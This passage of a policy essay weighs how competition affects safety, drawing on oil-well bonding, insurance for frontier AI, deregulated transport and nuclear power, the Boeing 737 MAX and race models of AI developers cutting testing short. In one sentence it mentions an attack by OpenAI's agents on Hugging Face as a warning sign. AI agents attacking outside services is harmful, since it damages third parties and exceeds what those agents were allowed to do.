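| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
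| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Many small companies left the industry, while the rule barely affected the largest. New companies also had to buy cover, which made it more expensive to enter.

Pollution fell at the same time. Companies leaving the industry had together been abandoning about 16 orphan wells a month, and after the rule they abandoned about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for other changes in the industry. Blowouts are rare and the records cover whole states, so the blowout percentages are rougher than the figures on orphan wells.

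The improvement came partly from better practices and partly from the companies with the worst records leaving. Boomhower found that most of their production moved to larger companies with cleaner records. Some expensive production, which may have been doing more harm than good, stopped altogether. In this industry, easy entry had let in companies that could compete partly because they would never pay for the damage they did.

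Large companies can still pass their liabilities on to smaller ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas wells often change hands, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, the wells produce similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so a company can save a good deal by selling old wells before it has to plug them. An AI developer could do something similar by leaving the riskiest uses of its model to small companies that license it or run its published weights.

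### Compulsory insurance for frontier AI

An insurer that charges careless developers more makes them pay every year for the risk of an unlikely catastrophe. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that governments should make frontier developers buy cover for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Developers won't buy enough voluntarily, because much of the benefit would go to victims they could not otherwise compensate. Their existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, and have low limits on each claim.

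Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a developer, refuse to cover it, or require safety measures as a condition of cover. They sometimes pay for research too. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash. An insurer has more reason to be strict than a credit rating agency, because it has to pay when it misjudges a risk. But claims may not arise for years, and Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business from each other. Some have encouraged clients to hide information or treat safety as a box-ticking exercise.

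The limit on cover also limits how strongly premiums can reward care. Suppose an insurer sells $20 billion of cover and thinks a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of needing all of it, against 0.2% for a careful one. At those odds the careless developer should pay $400 million a year and the careful one $40 million. Saving $360 million would matter a great deal to a start-up, but OpenAI was losing that much about every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The insurer would also have to estimate the odds of an accident that has never happened, and it would struggle to tell the two developers apart if it could see no more of their safeguards than customers can.

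Insurance would leave other gaps. Developers cannot insure against harm they cause on purpose, and no payout could compensate for human extinction. Trout also concedes that fair premiums alone would not slow a race to release first, because each developer would face the same trade-off as before. A government might cover losses above the commercial limit. The United States has done this for nuclear accidents and terrorism, but it has tended to charge flat fees, which give a careful company no discount.

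To avoid a price war between insurers, Trout would have one specialised insurer cover the few largest developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, which its customers own. The plan would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it controls. A single insurer could compare safety practices across the industry and spread the cost of research. The developers that owned it would have reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. They would also have a say in whether a newcomer could get cover. If the law required cover, they could keep a competitor out by judging it too risky, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that judgment was right.

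## Safety after airlines, trucking, railways and nuclear power were opened to competition

Transport and power generation have long accident records, which let insurers price accidents. The records also show how safety changed after governments began exposing these industries to more competition in the late 1970s.

| Industry | What the reform removed | Safety oversight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
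| US airlines, from 1978 | Federal control of fares, routes and entry | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified and inspected airlines |
| US trucking, from 1980 | Most federal limits on rates and entry | Limits on driving hours stayed; Congress added licence, vehicle and inspection rules |
| US railways, 1976 and 1980 | Most control of prices and of closing loss-making lines | Track and rolling-stock rules from the 1970s stayed |
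| British railways, from 1994 | The state-owned monopoly | The Railway Inspectorate stayed and grew |
| US nuclear plants, from the late 1990s | Regulated prices for about half the reactors | Federal licensing and inspection stayed |

The rail and nuclear cases are weaker evidence about the threat of entry, because new firms rushed only into airlines and trucking. American railways kept exclusive control of their tracks, and the number of major railroads fell from more than 40 in 1980 to seven by 2003. Britain invited companies to bid for the right to run its passenger trains. New owners took over the American reactors and had to sell their power at the market price.

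Accident rates in most of these industries had been falling long before the reforms. A rate that falls by 5% a year is 40% lower after ten years, so a reform can look successful even if it changed nothing. Researchers therefore usually extend the old trend past the date of the reform and compare it with the actual rates that followed.

### Airline accidents and engine overhauls

In *Fear of Flying?* (1991), the American economist Nancy Rose fitted a trend to large airlines' accidents per departure from 1955 to 1977. She found that the rates after 1978 stayed close to that trend, though they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990.

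The safety record looks less reassuring with other years and measures. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) instead extends the 1960–1978 trend forward. Accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980 and ended well above that line. Deaths per passenger mile stayed on their old trend until a run of crashes in the mid-1990s. Longer flights helped keep that rate down, because most of the risk comes at take-off and landing.

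Savage attributed the stalled accident rate to the lack of any later technology that matched the large gains from jets and better air traffic control in the 1960s. Deregulation could be to blame if it had delayed new aircraft, but Savage thought this far-fetched, since cheaper fuel would have given airlines a reason to keep their old jets anyway. Savage later reviewed the record through 2002 in *Deregulation and Safety* (2003) and found that fatal accidents had followed the earlier trend except around 1989 and 1990.

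The causes of accidents do not suggest that airlines neglected maintenance. Rose cites work by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, who found that accidents per departure at the established airlines fell by 54% from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%.

*Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) used engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney and found that airlines ran engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls after deregulation, but that the engines did not shut down in flight any more often. *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (Kennet, 1994) modelled an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the expected cost of an engine failure, and the model fitted the engine histories after deregulation but not before it. This probably means that airlines had been overhauling engines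 more often than was worthwhile while regulators protected their fares, so they could save money without making engines less reliable. The data covered only 42 engines, and the FAA still supervised maintenance after deregulation.

Spending on mechanics shifted between airlines more than it fell. According to *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics*, 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs moved from the established national airlines to smaller ones, which lowered mechanics' average earnings somewhat.

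### Thin margins and later accidents

If airlines take care because they have profits to lose, the less profitable ones should have more accidents. In 1986, Devra Golbe tested this using data on 11 large airlines from the 1960s. The more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. With so few airlines and accidents, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

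Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accidents with its profit margin the year before. The one-year lag matters because an accident also lowers profits. Rose controlled for flight length, experience, international and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year. An airline whose margin rose from 5% to 10% could expect about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal ones.

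The link between profit and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. It therefore probably doesn't arise because some airlines have managers who are good at both.

Rose also found that the link between profit margins and incidents, meaning hazardous events that stop short of an accident, depended strongly on airline size. Among 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, a margin five percentage points higher went with about 20% fewer incidents at the smallest airlines and 10–12% fewer at mid-sized ones, but higher margins went with slightly more reported incidents at the largest. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow when profits fall, and the FAA may watch them more closely.

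Three-quarters of Rose's accident data came from before deregulation, and Savage suggested that richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner. The early 1980s also fit the theory poorly. Those years were among the safest on record, even though a recession pushed several well-known airlines towards bankruptcy. Savage thought that struggling airlines might still have been benefiting from training and maintenance they had paid for earlier, or might have been lucky.

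A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a different pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and more likely to have accidents when they were close to their profit goal. Madsen suggests that managers who can just reach a target may trim safety spending to do so, perhaps without consciously deciding to. If that is right, a small squeeze on profits could be more dangerous than a large one.

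### New airlines and ValuJet

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins reported in 1989 that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight with an established American jet airline was 1 in 11.8 million between 1979 and 1986. On the 19 airlines that had entered since deregulation, it was 1 in 870,000. But the second estimate is based on only three fatal crashes, each on a different airline, so one crash more or fewer would have changed it a great deal.

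Studies that counted all accidents mostly found that newcomers did no worse. Rose cites a study of 105 airlines in which newcomers had less than half the accident rate of established airlines, possibly because the FAA scrutinized newly certified companies more closely. Counting all accidents may also partly hide the effect of inexperience, if inexperience affects serious errors more than minor ones. In Rose's own data, more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents, but experience made little difference to accidents overall.

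The second wave of newcomers had a worse record. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures between 1991 and 1995, compared with 5.05 at established ones, although their pilots strayed from instructions or rules less often. Savage estimated that the difference caused only about 1.3 extra deaths a year because the newcomers flew so few passengers.

The FAA struggled to keep up with the first wave of new airlines after deregulation. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The agency admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone while it certified new companies.

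ValuJet, a low-fare airline that began flying in October 1993, tested the FAA again. It kept costs down partly by contracting out its maintenance. This also kept its sunk costs low, which makes entry easy in Baumol's theory. According to Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?*, the airline had more than 284 "service difficulties" in under three years, and four incidents in the first five weeks of 1996 led the FAA to begin a special 120-day review. ValuJet agreed to extra pilot training and slower growth.

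On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) examined how the airline and its contractor SabreTech had handled oxygen generators, canisters that produce oxygen by a chemical reaction and become very hot. Workers had illegally loaded them as cargo. According to Lopez's summary of the findings for the trade press, SabreTech did not prepare or identify the canisters properly, ValuJet did not monitor SabreTech, and the Federal Aviation Administration had not carried out a 1988 recommendation on smoke detection in that type of cargo hold.

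Three days after the crash, the FAA's head, David Hinson, told senators that there was "no grey area" between a safe airline and an unsafe one, FlightGlobal reported. The agency began a 30-day investigation the next day. In June, under an agreement with the FAA, ValuJet stopped flying. It resumed at the end of September with fewer aircraft, and later merged with a smaller airline and took its name, AirTran. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, which critics had blamed for the agency's closeness to the airlines.

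The crash involved a new airline with a poor record, but established airlines used the same type of cargo hold. Opening the market to new airlines made the accident more likely because it let in a fast-growing company that did not supervise its contractor. The regulator had also seen the warning signs and responded too mildly.

### Trucks, pay and hours

Before 1980 a new trucking company had to persuade federal officials that the public needed its service. Congress ended most of that control, and many small firms entered. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara found in 1989 that the new firms had worse safety records than average.

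Savage's 2003 review shows that the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed about the same while the distance they drove doubled. Most of this improvement was part of a general trend, as safer cars, seat belts and less drunk driving lowered the fatal crash rate for all vehicles, though the rate for trucks fell somewhat faster. Congress also passed three laws between 1982 and 1986 that tightened vehicle standards, paid for roadside inspections and created a national commercial driving licence. According to Savage, the old limits on entry had kept out some unsafe companies, so the government had to replace them with explicit rules.

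In trucking, competition probably affected safety through drivers' pay. Rose found in 1987 that union drivers had earned about 50% more than non-union drivers before deregulation, and less than 30% more afterward. Most long-distance drivers earn a fixed amount per mile, and federal law does not entitle them to overtime pay. A driver who wants to earn $800 a week has to drive 2,000 miles at 40 cents a mile, but 2,667 miles at 30 cents, which adds about 12 hours of driving at 55 miles an hour. Federal rules limited driving hours throughout, but drivers kept their own logbooks and could falsify them.

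Michael Belzer, Daniel Rodriguez and Stanley Sedo estimated in 2002 that trucking companies that paid 10% more had about 9% fewer crashes. Better pay attracts experienced drivers and also lets drivers rest more, so shorter hours may not be the only reason for the difference. On drivers' own safety, *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation* (Savage, 2004) found that injury rates in trucking stayed stable for 30 years, with no sign that deregulation affected them. Lower pay may still have made drivers less safe than they would otherwise have been, while better roads and stricter rules made trucking safer overall.

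### Railways that could afford new track

American railways became less safe before deregulation. Federal price controls and a duty to keep loss-making lines open had left them short of money, and they cut spending on track just as heavier wagons came into use. Accidents caused by track defects rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978.

The Staggers Act of 1980 let railways negotiate prices with customers and shed unprofitable lines more easily. Railways' investment in track rose sharply from 1982. By the early 2000s the rate of collisions and derailments was a quarter of its 1978 peak. Railways had also reorganised their traffic so that trains spent much less time in yards, where most of those accidents happen.

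Economists disagree about how much of the improvement came from the reform. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, credits economic deregulation with the vast majority of it, citing work by its own researchers Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin. Safety regulators told Congress in 1995 that deregulation had merely given railways the money to do what inspectors were already asking. Savage could not separate the effects of investment and inspections, because both rose together for more than a decade. Inspectors began to cover much more track after 1978, just as accidents began to fall. Both changes started before the Staggers Act, which supports the regulators' account for the first few years.

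The railways spent more on safety when they earned more, which fits the franchise-value argument. They earned more without having to share their tracks with new competitors.

Britain split its state railway into about 100 organisations and privatised it from 1994. Andrew Evans, a specialist in transport risk, estimated how many accidents there would have been if safety had kept improving as it had under the old railway. The table uses the figures in his OECD report, *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), for the first nine or ten years after privatisation.

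| Type of accident | Expected from the old trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, excluding trespassers | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal collisions and derailments | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| All significant train accidents, most of them not fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans 2007) found that accidents of every type were below the trend from before privatisation. It found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe, but did not conclude that it had made it safer. There were too few fatal collisions and derailments to estimate the effect on them precisely, and the margin of error ranged from about 12 fewer accidents to 8 more. Deaths in these accidents were above the trend, at 59 against an expected 39.6, because 31 people died in a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in London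 in 1999.

The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that Ladbroke Grove, and a derailment at Hatfield in 2000, would not have happened under the old railway. A cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield after Railtrack, the private owner of the track, had handed maintenance to contractors. Evans found such arguments plausible but impossible to prove, because nobody can investigate the accidents that a reform prevented.

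Britain also had to correct its first arrangements for overseeing railway safety. Railtrack initially approved the safety plans of the train companies that paid to use its track. From 2000 the railway inspectorate approved them instead, because the government had decided that a company should not set safety standards for its own customers. The inspectorate grew from about 70 staff to 200.

### Reactors that earn nothing while they stand idle

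Under price regulation, an American electricity company could usually pass a reactor's costs on to its customers. From the late 1990s, companies sold about half the country's reactors to independent producers, which earned the wholesale price for the power they generated. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared several safety measures at the sold reactors and the others, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors.

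Independent owners can have more reason to make repairs than regulated ones because they bear the full loss from a shutdown. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour. A shutdown loses $960,000 a day in revenue and saves little, since most of the reactor's costs are fixed. Skipping a $500,000 repair adds a 5% chance of a fault that stops the reactor for two weeks. The expected loss is about $672,000, so an independent owner pays for the repair. If regulators let the owner recover nine-tenths of the loss from customers, the owner's expected loss falls to about $67,000, and skipping the repair is cheaper.

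Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, gave a similar reason for the improvement, that plant managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding safety incidents. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems with the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Selling the reactors probably did not make them less safe, but the evidence that it made them safer is weaker than Hausman's first result suggested.

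The cost of a shutdown gives a reactor's owner a reason to prevent faults that would stop the plant, but it can also tempt the owner to keep running and postpone looking for hidden faults. In late 2001 federal regulators wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner won a delay until mid-February. When workers examined the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten through its steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the cooling water.

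Regulators' scrutiny also seems to have improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events, even after allowing for many other differences.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Protection from new rivals does not guarantee caution either. Airbus and Boeing make nearly all the world's large airliners. To design an aircraft, a newcomer needs many years and billions of dollars that it mostly cannot recover if it fails. The Canadian company Bombardier tried to enter the market with its C Series jet but handed control of the programme to Airbus in 2018.

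Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the A320neo, in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, a longtime, loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but decided within weeks to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because it could deliver that sooner.

The 737 MAX's bigger engines could push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software that pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Airlines wanted to avoid retraining their crews, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An investigation by the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with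 Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to limit costs and protect its schedule.

The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

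The 737 MAX affair cost Boeing around $20 billion, but the risk of such losses had not made it careful enough. They looked unlikely when Boeing made its choices, whereas the loss of orders was immediate. A new competitor played some part, since Airbus had designed the A320neo partly in answer to Bombardier's new jet. But most of the pressure on Boeing came from an established rival's next product, as it does for the leading AI developers.

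### What carries over to AI

Governments kept their safety rules when they opened these industries to competition, and often tightened them or hired more inspectors, so none of the industries tested open entry without safety regulation. Elvik (2006), in *Economic deregulation and transport safety*, reviewed 25 studies and found no sign that deregulation had made transport more dangerous. That is good evidence that accident rates can fall under competition where inspectors are at work, but frontier AI mostly lacks inspectors. The American airline industry came closest to testing competition without them between 1978 and 1984, when the FAA neglected routine inspections and accidents did not rise. But the safety rules still applied, and many crews and mechanics had trained before deregulation.

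Engineers also knew how aircraft, track and reactors fail. Kennet could use counts of engine shutdowns to judge whether airlines had gone too long between overhauls. If an AI developer halves its testing, outsiders have no agreed count of failures by which to judge whether the tests it dropped were useful or wasteful.

In the older industries, frequent small accidents gave warning of larger ones. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.3 accidents a year, about one in eight of them fatal. AI models also fail in small ways, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a useful warning. But airlines were still flying many of the same types of jet in 1996 as in 1980, so the lessons of one accident stayed relevant for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, and learning about a fault in one model may help little with the next.

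When catastrophes are rare, a decade without one is weak evidence that competition has not raised the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, ten years pass without one 82% of the time. If competition doubles the annual chance to 4%, ten years still pass without one 66% of the time.

Insurers could use accident records to charge careless airlines more. Rose cites estimates that after a crash caused by pilot error, an airline's extra liability premiums over five years totaled about 90% of one year's premium. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

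The effect of failures on revenue may be a better guide to AI than the accident rates are. A fault that shuts down a reactor stops its owner's income the same day, whereas an AI developer with poor internal safeguards keeps selling tokens until something goes badly wrong. If a serious safety fault took all of OpenAI's products offline, the company would lose about $137 million a day at its late-2026 revenue, which would pay for a lot of testing. At present, a fault reduces a developer's revenue only if customers notice it or the developer decides to withdraw the product.

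In transport, the largest effects on safety came from customers who switched to a safer or more dangerous alternative. Savage estimated that airline deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air and prevented 200 to 300 on the roads, because lower fares led people to fly instead of drive. In freight, Kenneth Boyer estimated that deregulation moved enough goods from trains to trucks to cause 30 to 230 extra deaths a year. Cheaper AI could likewise save lives where it replaces something more dangerous. It could also draw customers from a well-guarded model to an open-weight one whose safeguards anyone can remove, and the harm would not show up in either developer's safety record.

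## Why competing to release first can cut testing short

While a developer tests a model, a rival can release first. In deciding whether to test for another month, the developer has to weigh the customers it would lose by being late against the accidents the tests might prevent.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later studies build on. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

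The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers. Here e is the teams' "enmity", or how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

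Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the leader's lead. It would then win an AI that works with that lower probability. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The second team holds back as long as

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − lead

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this:

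winner's safety = lead / e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing. At this level of enmity, a rival's safe win is worth half as much to it as its own, so its expected payoff is 0.2 either way. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

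In this model of the race, the winner's safety depends on its lead, not its capability, so two evenly matched teams take equally little care whether both are excellent or both are poor. That is worrying because two developers shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October 2026, though nobody knows how to convert index points into the model's units.

Teams can also become safer if they mind losing less. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by every team to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the teams pledge half and consider money going to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster. In the example, the pledge lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31 and raises the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.64.

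### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1. At that maximum, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
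| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team bears the extra risk only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Each team therefore takes less care as the number of teams grows.

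More teams can make the race safer when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If the maximum capability is 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race is safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities, because teams that discover they are close together cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, qualified this by adding luck, so that the team with the higher score does not always win. Teams that learn about each other may also discover that they are far apart and compete less. As an example, they cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done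 nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The teams in these models choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does next. If firms can respond, information has another benefit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each may hold back because it can see that the other is holding back. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. AI developers can see one another's released models but not what they are still working on, so they may know that the race is close without knowing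 enough to trust a rival to slow down.

### Release now or test first

Losing a race for customers is rarely as final as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a developer that releases second can still sell its AI system. The two-firm model by Choi and colleagues, the economists who also worked out the liability formula, centers on how much the second developer can sell.

Two firms each have a new AI model that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its model now, or test it in the first of two periods and release it in the second. As in the single-developer case, a safe model earns its firm 1 in any period when the firm has the market to itself, and a firm that releases an unsafe model incurs a liability L and then withdraws it. Firms that sell at the same time share the market, and each one's profit or liability shrinks in proportion.

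If one firm releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives, and the latecomer gets the rest. The first-mover advantage over an even split is therefore k − 1/2. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage: users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, a better model speeds up research on the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once a model has learned their habits.

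The two firms' risks are also correlated, because developers use similar methods and their models tend to share faults. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of being unsafe. If the risks were independent, both models would be safe 49% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance S that both are safe is

S = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.595

Suppose also that L is 3 and that testing catches every unsafe model. For a firm alone in the market, the expected payoff in the first period from releasing an untested model is

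E = 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

A firm with no rival would wait. It would earn 0.7 on average in the second period, whereas releasing at once would bring the total down to 0.5. (If E were positive, every firm would release at once, with or without a rival.)

Now suppose that the firm has a rival that is releasing early. If the firm also releases early, it takes half the market in the first period and therefore half the expected loss, E/2. Its timing affects its second-period profit only if both models are safe. If its own model is unsafe, it sells nothing in the second period either way, and if only the rival's is unsafe, it gets the whole market either way. If both are safe, an early firm has half the market and a late one has 1 − k, a difference of k − 1/2. Releasing early therefore pays when

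E/2 + d × S × (k − 1/2) > 0

where d is the weight the firm gives to the second period compared with the first.

If the rival is waiting, a firm that releases early has the first period to itself and bears the whole expected loss. In the second period it keeps k of the market instead of half. Releasing early pays when

E + d × S × (k − 1/2) > 0

With d = 1, the first condition holds when k is above about 0.67 and the second when k is above about 0.84. For any k, each firm earns 0.40 if both wait and 0.30 if both release early. The table shows what each earns if one waits and the other releases early.

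| Share the early firm keeps (k) | Early firm's profit if its rival waits | Waiting firm's profit if its rival releases early | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.34 | Both wait |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.22 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.16 | Both release early |

At k = 0.9, a firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early and each earns 0.30 instead of the 0.40 it would earn if both waited. A promise to wait would not help unless someone could enforce it, because a firm could earn 0.44 by breaking the promise while its rival waited.

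### Fear of missing out

At k = 0.8, each firm does best by matching the other. If its rival waits, a firm earns 0.40 by waiting too and 0.38 by releasing early. If its rival releases early, the firm earns only 0.22 by waiting, so it releases early too. Choi and colleagues call this second outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out", which neither firm wants but neither can escape alone.

Neither firm has a reason to break an agreement to wait if it is fairly sure the other will keep it. By waiting, a firm gains about 0.02 if its rival also waits, but loses about 0.08 if the rival releases early. It should therefore wait only if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that its rival will.

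*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if their competitors slowed down too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements are equally consistent with k = 0.8 and k = 0.9, because in both cases each firm earns more if both wait. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know what each company would do if it were certain the others were waiting.

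In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whether firms race depends on the risk of disaster. They always race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back if they are rational when it is high, at least in equilibria where they respond only to their current positions. A race is therefore most likely when the risk is low, or when the firms think it is.

### Why easier late entry helps

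When a firm can easily enter late, k falls because the early firm keeps fewer customers. If k falls from 0.9 to 0.8, waiting becomes possible. At 0.7, a firm is willing to wait if it thinks there is at least a 19% chance that its rival will wait too. At 0.6, neither firm releases early, whatever it expects its rival to do.

The threat of entry can start this race or weaken it, depending on when the entrant could arrive. A lone firm waits, but the possibility that a rival will release first makes it hurry. If a rival could arrive later and still win nearly half the market, a firm loses less by releasing second.

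k is hard to estimate for frontier AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a late entrant can copy the leader's research, learn more about what customers want and face clearer regulation. It cites work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first, in which case firms have little reason to cut safety for speed. The quick turnover of popular models on OpenRouter suggests that k is low, but higher switching costs or a leader's faster research could raise it.

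Choi and colleagues suggest that governments support open-weight models, because cheap alternatives reduce the first-mover advantage. They also want to give academic researchers access to computing power and data, partly to encourage a wider variety of methods. Variety matters because firms have more reason to race when their models share faults. If the two models share all their faults, S rises from 0.595 to 0.7, since a safe model is then certain to face a safe competitor, and releasing first is worth more. Both firms then release early whenever k is above about 0.79, instead of 0.84. Open-weight models could reduce the pressure to race by lowering k, but they could also increase it by leading many companies to build on the same model and inherit its faults. In this example, a drop of about 0.05 in k would offset the rise from partial to complete correlation.

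### Money, optimism and the future market

The race gets worse if firms cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. If each firm could pay only 2.5 of the 3 it owed, E would be −0.05, and both would release early even at k = 0.6.

Optimism about a model's safety can also cut testing short. A firm that believes its model has a 25% chance of being unsafe, rather than 30%, expects to break even on an untested release, so it gains by releasing early if there is any first-mover advantage. At k = 0.7, a rival that still believes the risk is 30% would then do better to follow than to wait. If both firms had believed the risk was 30%, they could have waited. One optimistic firm can therefore lead a more cautious competitor to release early, even if the optimistic firm is wrong about the risk.

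A larger future market also makes the race worse, although in the franchise-value argument it makes a firm more careful. If the second period matters twice as much (d = 2), both firms release early whenever k is above about 0.67. In this model, an accident does not cost a firm its future profits, because tests would have kept an unsafe AI model off the market anyway. A firm that releases early therefore risks only the liability, while a firm that releases late loses part of the future market even if its AI model is safe. For a real developer, an accident might also destroy the rest of its business, so a larger future market would give it reasons both to race and to be careful.

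### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the other's release. This can happen only if testing is imperfect, since otherwise there would be nothing more to learn from a release.

Suppose the two models share all their faults, tests catch 86% of unsafe models and k is 0.6. If both firms release at once, each earns 0.25 on average, because the first period reveals any fault that tests would have missed. If both wait, each earns 0.23. But a firm that waits while its rival releases earns 0.28, because the rival's release shows whether its own model is safe. A firm that releases alone earns only 0.22. So neither goes first, although both would earn more by releasing together than by waiting.

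A firm may also wait in the hope that its rival will fail. If the two models' risks are unrelated and there is no first-mover advantage, a rival that releases early may cause an accident and leave the market to the firm that waited.

Choi and colleagues found that firms tend to rush when the danger is moderate and hold back when it is greater. For example, if k = 0.8 and the liability equals one period's profit, firms switch from rushing to holding back when the chance that a model is unsafe reaches about 62%, setting aside races driven by fear of missing out. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

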